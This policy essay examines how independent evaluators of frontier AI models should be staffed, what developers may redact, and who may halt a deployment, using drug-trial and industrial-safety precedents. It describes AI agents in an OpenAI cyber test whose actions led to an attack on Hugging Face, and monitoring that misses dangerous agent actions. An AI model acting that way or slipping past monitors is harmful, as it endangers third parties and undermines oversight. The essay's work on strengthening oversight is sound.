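- One analyst is married to a Northgate salesperson.
- Another analyst plays football every week with a Northgate engineer.

The contract bars Marlow for now, because it is large compared with the budget and Marlow would be judging filters it had helped to build. If Marlow gives up the contract, it can take the job a year later.

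By then the team leader will have been away from Northgate for at least 22 months, so the recusal will soon end. The analyst married to the salesperson must stay out while the marriage and the job both last. The footballer can take part but should not assess the friend's work. Marlow must publish the value of the tokens and the competitor's stake, and readers can decide how much these matter. Four of the six can start with no delay beyond the first year, and Marlow can look for replacements among its 14 other employees.

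### Whether enough evaluators would remain

The best argument for leniency is that strict rules could exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. Even METR has only about 35 staff, according to Gyges. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. An evaluator with no ties to anyone in the field may not know what to look for.

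Most of the rules would exclude fewer evaluators than they seem to, because they apply to one developer at a time. A researcher who left OpenAI last year and has sold their shares could not assess OpenAI yet but could assess Google. Requiring disclosure excludes nobody. The rules that bar a whole organisation mostly concern things it can change, such as a side contract or dependence on one group of donors.

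Recused experts can still be useful. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects, as Bak-Coleman describes. Similarly, a former Northgate engineer on an evaluation team could explain how the company's monitoring works and suggest where to look, then leave the others to test it and write the conclusions. The report should name the engineer and describe their role.

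The field is also small partly because there is little money in it. Under the pooled-fund proposal, one of the smaller contributors would pay $10 million. If employing an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, that would fund 33 of them, almost as many people as METR employs. New evaluators would take time to train, but many capable researchers work in universities, security companies and government laboratories, and steady funding would give them a reason to move.

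Some subjects will have only one or two experts for years, and all of them may have ties. The body that assigns evaluators could then grant an exception for a single assessment. It should publish its reasons before the work starts and add a second evaluator from outside the field. Like the European Medicines Agency with its mixed safety committees, it should also avoid calling the result independent.

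In the first year or two, the rules would still make some evaluations start late or go to less experienced people, who might miss a real danger. That is a reason to phase in the waiting periods, beginning with the evaluators who sign the conclusions. The bans on shares, on pay that depends on the finding and on undisclosed job talks should apply at once, since an evaluator can comply with them without finding new experts.

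## Who should control what evaluators publish?

Evaluators should decide what their reports conclude, and developers should be able to remove only specific secrets from the evidence, usually for a limited time. The current agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly protect the conclusions but protect the evidence much less, because they let the developer object to almost anything not already public.

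### How a redaction right becomes a veto

A veto lets a developer stop a report from being published. METR's early agreements with companies came close to a veto, since METR had to submit certain reports for review and approval. A redaction right lets the developer remove information, but the evaluator still publishes the report and decides its conclusions. In its pilot at four companies in early 2026, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and then made only minor changes.

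Some redactions leave out little that matters to readers. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report that OpenAI had received. Sato said the omissions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

Some redactions can destroy a finding. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring misses 40% of the dangerous actions its AI agents take in tests. If the company removes the figure, the evaluator can still report that the monitoring often fails. If the company also removes the description of the tests, readers cannot judge how serious the finding is. If the company treats the failure itself as confidential, the evaluator cannot report the finding at all, even though the company has no veto over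 publication. A right to remove "any non-public information" allows all three redactions, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

Delay can have the same effect. A company that takes four months to review a report may finish after it has replaced the evaluated model.

Readers are worst off when they don't know that something is missing from a report, so evaluators need at least the right to tell them.

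### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR held that right in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

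They estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but they were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals' work.

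METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Because the hidden evidence is ambiguous, readers lose more by not seeing it than they would if it were a single decisive number. They have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, as well as trusting METR to report it honestly.

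The benchmark analysis, which METR could publish, is a poor substitute for the evidence it could not. The analysis gave a figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers who find 1.4 more convincing cannot check whether the unpublished evidence would change their minds.

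Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. The public knows that METR saw no bottleneck strong enough to stop it, but cannot examine METR's reasoning.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how one company uses AI to speed up its research could help rivals do the same, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down. But almost any evidence about research speed could help a rival a little, so readers can't tell from this reason alone whether a given redaction was necessary or just convenient for Anthropic.

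There is no sign that Anthropic used its redaction rights to hide criticism. In a separate review of the company's August risk report, under the same terms, METR was free to publish the figure of 1.97 behind Anthropic's claim of "less than two". The redactions in the main assessment did not amount to a veto, but they left readers to rely on expert opinion when they might otherwise have been able to check the argument themselves.

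### Publication terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce also let the evaluator write its own conclusions and say when redactions have affected them. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce has published its terms.

| Evaluator | What the developer can seek to remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
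| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

As written, Apollo's terms are the best of the three because they forbid redacting a finding for being unfavourable. The rule will be hard to apply, though, since an unfavourable finding about a company's internal systems nearly always contains something confidential. OpenAI could object to the confidential detail, and Apollo could not easily show that the real objection was to the finding.

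Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in an internal one. Transluce could publish only the reassuring result about the released model, perhaps with a warning that restrictions had affected its conclusions. OpenAI effectively has a veto over findings about internal models, and the Hugging Face attack resulted from this kind of internal use.

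The complete findings will still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the power to halt a release. This guards against managers who might hide bad findings, but it does not help regulators or customers, who will not know what the committee read or whether it acted.

Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

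There is a good argument for this rule. An engineer may be mistaken, or may describe a plan that the company has since dropped. The company will also find it harder to disown a formal statement than an engineer's casual remark.

The rule works less well when the information is embarrassing. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off an alarm for two weeks to meet a deadline. Apollo would have to confirm this before using it, and asking OpenAI would reveal that somebody had talked. If only five people knew the alarm was off, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. Apollo could avoid asking by finding the gap in the alarm's records, but only if it has access to them.

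### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Employees have reason to worry about being identified. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that three researchers accused of sharing information with METR had left the company. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

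OpenAI's case is that a company cannot let each employee choose which secrets to share with which outsiders. Even when the recipient is honest, an employee may not know that a harmless-looking document reveals a security weakness, and the company cannot protect information if it does not know who has it.

The case for the researchers is that the recipient was METR, which is neither a competitor nor a newspaper. OpenAI itself had recently let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. If the information concerned safety, it made sense to tell an evaluator, and an employee may have distrusted the official channels.

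Both sides could be right, since an employee can break a reasonable rule to report a real danger. The public evidence does not show whether that happened here. Whatever the three did, their former colleagues now have a reason to avoid unofficial conversations with evaluators, and OpenAI's approved list already restricts Apollo's official ones.

A protected channel would be fairer to both sides. Any employee could discuss safety privately with an embedded evaluator, and the company could not punish the employee for it. The evaluator would already be bound to keep the company's secrets, and the protection would not cover copying files onto a home computer or passing them to a rival. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company, but it does not include outside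 evaluators among those recipients.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

Evaluators also need someone they can alert when a company misrepresents unpublished results they have seen. The board monitoring AstraZeneca's US Covid-19 vaccine trial, an ordinary data monitoring committee, was in this position in March 2021.

On 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The board had seen newer data, which suggested the vaccine was 69% to 74% effective. That day, the board wrote to the company and to federal officials, complaining that AstraZeneca had chosen the most favourable data over the most recent and complete.

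The board did not have to publish the complaint itself. One recipient was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government body that had convened the board. Shortly after midnight, the institute announced the board's concern that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the results.

AstraZeneca replied that 79% was the result of a planned interim analysis. On 25 March it published a fuller analysis of 190 cases, which put the vaccine's effectiveness at 76%.

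| Source of the figure | Symptomatic cases | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, 22 March | 141 | 79% |
| Board's letter, the same day | Not stated publicly | 69% to 74% |
| AstraZeneca, 25 March | 190 | 76% |

The vaccine worked well by any of these figures, and a public quarrel over a few percentage points may have frightened people away from it. That is a drawback of letting an oversight body object in public. But the objection led to a better figure within three days, and a private complaint might have achieved nothing.

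METR played a similar role when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In both cases the company's statement was defensible but more flattering than the full evidence. But the vaccine board could turn to a public institution that AstraZeneca did not control. If Anthropic had redacted the 1.97 figure, METR could have told readers that something important was missing, but it had no such institution to publish a correction.

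### How much evidence the public should see

The strongest case for publishing evidence comes from Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing a personal view. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argued in September that it is too early to rely on evaluators to "verify" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

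Cotra expects that companies would learn from one another's safety methods, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' risk reports for this purpose but find too little practical detail in them. Cotra also thinks scientists outside the industry could help write safety standards, and that they have less to gain from fast development than the companies' employees do.

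Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. Outsiders can hardly tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one if the evaluator gives only a verdict. If it also explains its evidence and methods, other scientists can find mistakes, and a developer gains less by choosing a lenient evaluator. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult questions of judgement.

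Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the incident about as well as someone at METR. The November assessment was too heavily redacted for outside readers to interpret it that well.

Anthropic's case for withholding evidence is that some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This works if the public trusts the evaluator, but when two evaluators disagree, people have little basis for judging who is right.

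These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of information. Cotra's argument about companies learning from one another supports publishing a good method for monitoring AI agents, since both companies become safer if a rival copies it. The argument doesn't extend to a faster way to train models, which would speed up the race if copied. Anthropic's fear of helping other developers go faster applies to such training methods, but hardly to monitoring methods.

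The November assessment was a hard case because the evidence that AI was speeding up research may also have shown how to speed it up. The public still has a strong interest in that evidence, since it bears on how long governments have to prepare. Withholding it from the public is reasonable in this case only if someone outside the company can see it.

### Rules for redaction

An agreement should list the permitted grounds for redaction instead of letting the developer redact anything non-public. Security, dangerous technical knowledge, trade secrets and personal privacy are enough. Embarrassment, a falling share price and the risk of a lawsuit should not count. A developer could still call almost anything a trade secret, so it should have to explain what a competitor could do with each piece of information it wants to remove as a trade secret.

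Most secrets also lose their value with time. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and evaluators could adopt a similar practice. The right delay depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Main danger of publishing it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| How often a safeguard fails | Bad publicity for the developer | At once |
| How to exploit a particular flaw | Attacks | After the developer fixes it, normally within 90 days |
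| Training methods and computing figures | Faster rivals | After about a year |
| Instructions that would help build a weapon | Mass harm | Never |
| Names of employees who raised concerns | Retaliation | Only with their consent |

The one-year period for training methods is a rough guess, and a developer should be able to ask for an extension. If the developer has not objected to a passage by a set deadline, say 15 working days, the evaluator should be free to publish it.

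**A neutral arbiter** should settle the disputes that remain. The board committee that hears Transluce's complaints is not neutral, because it belongs to OpenAI. It would be better to use a lawyer and a technical expert whom both sides accept or a public body appoints. They would read the disputed passages in full and rule within two weeks. This would add a little delay and let two more people see secrets, though only those in dispute.

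Until arbiters exist, a second evaluator could at least comment on the redactions. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. If a second evaluator had done the same for METR's own November assessment, readers would have known whether another expert thought the redactions were necessary.

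The developer's board and a regulator should both receive a full report. The board can act quickly and already has a duty to know about serious risks, but its members may share the managers' interest in keeping a problem quiet. A regulator has less reason to hide problems and can compare several companies. No US regulator routinely receives such reports, which is why Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's assessment in full. Routine reporting would be better, because a subpoena depends on politicians taking an interest. The regulator should also be able to publish a correction, as the health institute did with AstraZeneca's figures. Freedom-of-information laws should exempt the secrets in the report.

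Protection from retaliation has to cover the evaluator as well as the employees who talk to it. The developer should promise not to sue over a report that followed the agreed process, and not to respond to it by withdrawing access or free use of its models. Evaluators censor themselves when they depend on a developer's goodwill, and redaction rules can't prevent this because they only apply to what has been written. In its early 2026 pilot, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety, although customers and governments would have found them useful.

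Developers may resist these terms, and as long as access is voluntary, they can refuse it. An evaluator might then have to choose between a heavily redacted report and no report. METR was right to accept the redactions in November, because even without most of the evidence, the public learned something important that Anthropic's own report had not made clear. Under the stricter rules, Anthropic could still have kept its training methods from competitors, but it would have had to justify each redaction to an arbiter. A regulator would have had the analysis of bottlenecks in November, and everyone else could have expected to read most of it by the end of 2027.

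## Who should be able to stop a deployment?

An evaluator should be able to place a short hold on an AI model when a test result crosses a limit that the evaluator and developer agreed on beforehand, and a public authority should decide whether the hold continues. A hold is a binding, time-limited stop on training, internal use or release. No private evaluator of frontier models has this power today. Giving evaluators this power would go further than current practice in functional safety and clinical trials, where the independent reviewer recommends an action and someone else decides whether to take it.

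### What gives a recommendation its force

Functional safety assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, but they cannot stop a company from starting up its plant. In the mining scheme that Sammarco and Fries adapted from IEC 61508, the assessor records whether each gap comes from missing, insufficient or inappropriate evidence, and reports what the supplier must fix to earn full acceptance.

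A rejection is still hard to ignore. The 61508 Association explains in its 2019 guidance that owners of dangerous equipment have a duty of care, and that most developed countries punish negligent owners severely. An assessment helps an owner show that it took reasonable care, so an owner that goes ahead after a rejection creates evidence against itself. A customer can also make acceptance a condition of payment, and a certifier or regulator can refuse approval.

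The assessment must also come before the hazard exists, for instance while the reactor is still empty. The Association complains that operators often plan only one assessment, immediately before start-up, when its findings come too late to prevent wasted work. An AI developer that first calls in an evaluator a week before a launch has the same problem, and waiting that long also makes any delay more expensive.

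A trial's data monitoring committee has no veto either. The FDA states in its 2024 draft guidance that the sponsor makes the final decision on stopping a trial. But sponsors almost always accept the committee's recommendations, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lectures on trial statistics.

One reason is that a sponsor cannot easily keep a safety recommendation to itself. US regulations require the sponsor to investigate whether it must report the finding behind the recommendation to the FDA. The draft asks sponsors to tell the FDA about every safety recommendation, even when the regulations do not require a report.

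The committee can also recommend something milder than ending the trial, such as a lower dose, a warning to patients, or a pause in recruitment until it resolves an uncertainty. Evaluators could do the same with a model. If it is dangerous only when it can browse the web, the developer could release it without browsing.

### The FDA's clinical hold

If a sponsor ignores a serious danger, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, no new patients may join a suspended trial. Patients already enrolled normally stop taking the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

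The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold for reasons including an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and misleading information about the drug. It can also do so because the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. AI regulation needs this last ground most, because the developer controls the evidence. If a regulator could act only on proof of danger, a developer could avoid a hold by withholding information from evaluators.

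The procedure limits the damage from a mistaken hold:

1. The FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
2. It can then impose the hold by telephone, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.
3. The sponsor answers every deficiency in writing.
4. The FDA reviews a complete answer within 30 days, and the trial cannot resume until the FDA says so.

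A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration. In the FDA's experience, discussion resolves most potential holds before the agency has to issue an order, though the threat of an order presumably helps. In the worst cases, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the FDA to go further and terminate the sponsor's permission to test the drug, which ends every trial that depends on that permission.

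### Limits agreed before the results

A committee that checks a trial's results several times has several chances to mistake luck for a real difference between treatments. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A single test at the end of the trial therefore gives a false alarm in 5% of trials where the treatments are equally good.

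Checking a trial five times at equally spaced points, with the 5% test each time, raises the false alarm rate to 14.2%, according to the University of Washington. With twenty checks it is 24.8%. Five unrelated tests would give 22.6%. The rate for five checks of one trial is lower because each check reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter limit every time. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, who would go on to chair the LIGHT trial's committee, proposed limits that start out extremely strict and relax as data accumulates. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter from a biostatistics course, gives both sets for five looks:

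| Look | Unadjusted test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.28% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.17% |
| False alarms overall | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming limits are expressed as z-scores. A z-score is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For five looks, the z-score needed at look *i* is 4.56 divided by the square root of *i*, so it falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

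The University of Washington's lectures describe a trial of AZT, a drug doctors hoped would stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group, a z-score of 4.03. That would be more than enough to recommend stopping at the third of five looks at the data, where the limit is 2.63, but not at the first, when a few unusual cases can produce a striking result.

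These limits are for deciding that a treatment works. The FDA's draft says that stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof, since continuing would expose patients to a drug that may be injuring them. Members can depart from the limits, but they must explain why they did not follow the agreed plan.

AI developers test many checkpoints of a model, so they face the same problem of repeated looks. Repetition can also hide a danger. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in five chance of passing a certain safety test. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the best result, the model has a 67% chance of passing, assuming the runs are independent. The plan should therefore fix both the number of runs and the score that counts as a failure.

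OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what can happen when a developer lacks a complete plan. OpenAI planned to update its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company designated Astra as critical for cyberattacks before making the update. OpenAI paused some training and testing, and in August it promised new safeguards. But it was choosing those safeguards while a valuable model was waiting for release, which gave it a commercial incentive to settle for weaker ones.

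### How likely must harm be?

A limit should reflect both the harm from releasing a dangerous model and the loss from delaying a safe one. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause serious harm if the developer releases it, *H* the severity of that harm, and *D* the loss from a needless delay.

- Releasing the model costs *p* × *H* on average.
- Stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, because the delay is needless only if the model was safe.

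Stopping has the lower expected loss when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If a needless delay would cost $100 million and the harm would cost $10 billion, the threshold is 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the harm in this example is ten times OpenAI's financial minimum.

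The developer would probably not pay for all of that harm. Victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. If the developer bears only $1 billion of the harm but the whole cost of the delay, its own threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%.

When the chance of harm is between 1% and 9%, a developer that cares only about its own money will release a model that everyone else would want it to hold back. At a 4% chance, for instance, releasing the model costs the world $400 million on average and stopping it costs $96 million. The developer's share of the expected harm is only $40 million, which is less than the cost of stopping, so it releases the model. This can happen even if nobody is dishonest or careless, and the developer and the evaluator agree completely about the evidence.

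The thresholds depend on the ratio of *D* to *H*, so they change a great deal with the cost of delay:

| Cost of a needless delay | Threshold if all $10 billion of harm counts | Threshold for a developer that bears $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| $100 million | 1% | 9% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 50% |

A stop of a few days is thus reasonable on much weaker evidence than a stop of several months.

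This calculation can guide the choice of who should decide, but it is a poor way to make the decision, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a 2% chance. Even when testers can try to trigger a failure repeatedly, they need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and many of the worst outcomes can't be tested repeatedly.

The rule also assumes that a delay prevents the harm. If the developer has only an even chance of finding and fixing the fault, the threshold in the main example doubles to about 2%. A rival may also release something equally dangerous in the meantime. Delay can itself harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from the model's medical research, and *D* should include that harm. For a disaster that could kill most of humanity, *H* is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. The rule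 would then forbid nearly every deployment, which mainly shows that multiplying harms by guessed probabilities stops being useful at that extreme.

### Who can halt a model today

A developer's executives can stop a model at any stage, and their own policies sometimes require them to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, so it doesn't guarantee that an evaluator's warning will be considered.

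The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee ranks above OpenAI's executives. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not its shareholders' profits. On paper, this puts the committee's threshold closer to 1% than to 9%.

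The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested two delays, that nobody had resisted, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is strong enough for its task. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. In September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two newly appointed directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

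Directors also cannot stop a test they haven't heard of, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an internal test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack followed that month.

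Like other company boards, Anthropic's can overrule or replace managers. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. People without a direct stake in the company's profits therefore have a say in who runs it. But choosing directors is a slow way to influence a decision about one model, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

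Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act on an evaluation by its own experts, so this is the closest existing parallel to the FDA's clinical hold. This power works best on models that are on sale in Europe, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission may therefore have little power over an internal test like the one at OpenAI.

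The United States stopped a release before Europe did. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order issued earlier in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has one in practice.

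The episode showed that a government can halt a frontier model within days, but it is a bad example to follow for safety decisions. Export controls are designed to restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, and they don't set out how dangerous a model must be before the government withdraws it. Without a published limit, developers can't know what to prepare for, and the public can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to companies they like and companies they don't.

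### A federal evaluator that cannot block

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI had proposed a federal system in which the government would test models but could not block their release. CAISI, the government's evaluation body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. If it did not finish by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The proposal would also override state laws on frontier AI.

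The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of the plan and concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The plan would make developers liable for severe harm, which might give them a reason to heed a bad result, but it does not define "severe risk" and states the liability as a single principle.

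A deadline can be reasonable. Drug trials in the United States can also start by default, 30 days after the sponsor applies, unless the FDA objects. But the FDA can object because the application is incomplete, so a sponsor can't start a trial by withholding information until the deadline passes. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that answered CAISI's questions slowly might get to release its model because time ran out. Congress could fix this by starting the review period only when CAISI has everything it asked for, and by letting CAISI order a hold.

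Anthropic published a rival plan, based on aviation, eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block a deployment that fails its tests or reverse one that has already happened. But both plans need tests that do not exist yet. The Institute notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or an AI's ability to improve itself.

### Five ways to act on a bad finding

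Suppose an evaluator believes that a new model has a 4% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and the developer agrees. What happens next depends on the authority behind the finding:

| Option | What the finding triggers | Who decides about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A report to the developer | The developer |
| Comply or explain | The developer must follow the advice or publish its reasons | The developer, in public |
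| Escalation | The report goes to people who can overrule the managers | A board committee or regulator |
| Short hold | The release stops for a fixed period | The evaluator at first, then a regulator |
| Licence | The developer cannot start without approval | A regulator |

**Advice** leaves the decision with a company whose own threshold is 9%, so the release goes ahead. A monitoring committee's advice works better in clinical trials because the sponsor knows the FDA will examine the trial later. Most AI developers face no equivalent examination, so copying the committee without the regulator would leave out the stronger check.

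Under **comply or explain**, a developer that releases a model its evaluator considers too dangerous must publicly explain why. If an accident follows, victims could use the explanation in a lawsuit, and that prospect makes the developer behave as though it bore more of the harm. A contract could introduce this rule now, without a regulator. But the developer can give a vague explanation and cite security as the reason, so the evaluator should have the right to publish a reply.

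**Escalation** moves the decision from managers to a board committee or a regulator. A committee with a duty to the public might stop a release that managers would approve, as OpenAI's committee apparently has. But directors depend on the company for information and may not want to cost it $100 million. Escalation to a regulator is safer, as long as the regulator has the power to act and someone available to read the report the day it arrives.

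**A short hold** reverses the default. The release stops unless somebody allows it to continue, so a slow committee or an overworked agency no longer helps the developer. A short hold also costs less. If a month's delay costs $100 million, a two-week hold costs about $50 million, and the threshold for imposing it falls to about 0.5%, which the 4% model would clearly exceed. Two weeks is enough time to repeat a test and question the people who ran it, though often not enough to repair a model.

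**A licence** would require the developer to convince a regulator that the risk was below 1%. This suits dangerous steps that nobody can undo, such as letting the public download a model, since no later order can recall every copy. But a regulator without reliable tests will either refuse almost everything or approve models based on paperwork. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX without learning enough about its software. A licence to release a model would also not restrict internal use unless the law covered that separately.

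### Whether evaluators should have the power themselves

The main reason to let evaluators stop a deployment is speed. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. A regulator or a committee of part-time directors that heard about it on Monday would have been too late. An embedded evaluator might already have been looking at the records. It might have misjudged them, as OpenAI's own staff did, but it would have had less reason to keep the tests on schedule.

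An evaluator also earns nothing from a release, so it has no reason to prefer the developer's 9% threshold to the public's 1%. But it may be too cautious, because everyone will blame it if it approves a model before a disaster, while hardly anyone will notice if it delays a safe one. It also doesn't bear the losses from a delay. Without limits agreed beforehand, it might stop models at a risk far below 1%. Such limits therefore protect the developer from an overcautious evaluator, in addition to protecting the public.

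Even a well-run system would produce many needless holds. Suppose one release in 100 would cause a $10 billion accident, and an evaluator's test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In 100 releases, the evaluator would impose on average about five needless holds and 0.8 justified ones, so roughly six holds in seven would be unnecessary. At $100 million each, the needless holds would cost about $500 million, while the justified ones could prevent $8 billion of harm. The system would be well worth having, but most holds would look like mistakes, and the evaluator would need protection from politicians and shareholders who criticized it for them.

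Careless statistics could make the system a net loss for the developer. If the evaluator tested each model at five stages and used an unadjusted 5% test each time, needless holds would rise to about 14 and cost $1.4 billion. That is still much less than the harm prevented, but it is more than the $800 million the developer would save if it bore a tenth of the harm, so developers would have good reason to call the system unfair.

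The most serious objection to letting evaluators stop a deployment is that they could lose the access they need to judge the model. The 61508 Association wants assessments to be constructive and collaborative, and even suggests that an assessor take a less critical approach if the team becomes defensive. That advice goes too far, because a team may be defensive about the thing that is wrong. But people speak more freely to someone who can't shut down their project. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that fears being stopped can invite a different evaluator, or none. Evaluators with the power to stop a deployment therefore also need a legal right to the evidence.

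Letting evaluators stop a deployment also raises a problem of legitimacy, because a small nonprofit that nobody elected could interrupt a product that millions of people use. The nonprofit could also be sued for more money than it will ever have, and that risk would keep it from using the power at all. These are strong reasons not to give evaluators a permanent veto. They are weaker reasons not to let evaluators pause a deployment for two weeks, after which a public authority decides, provided the law protects evaluators who act in good faith.

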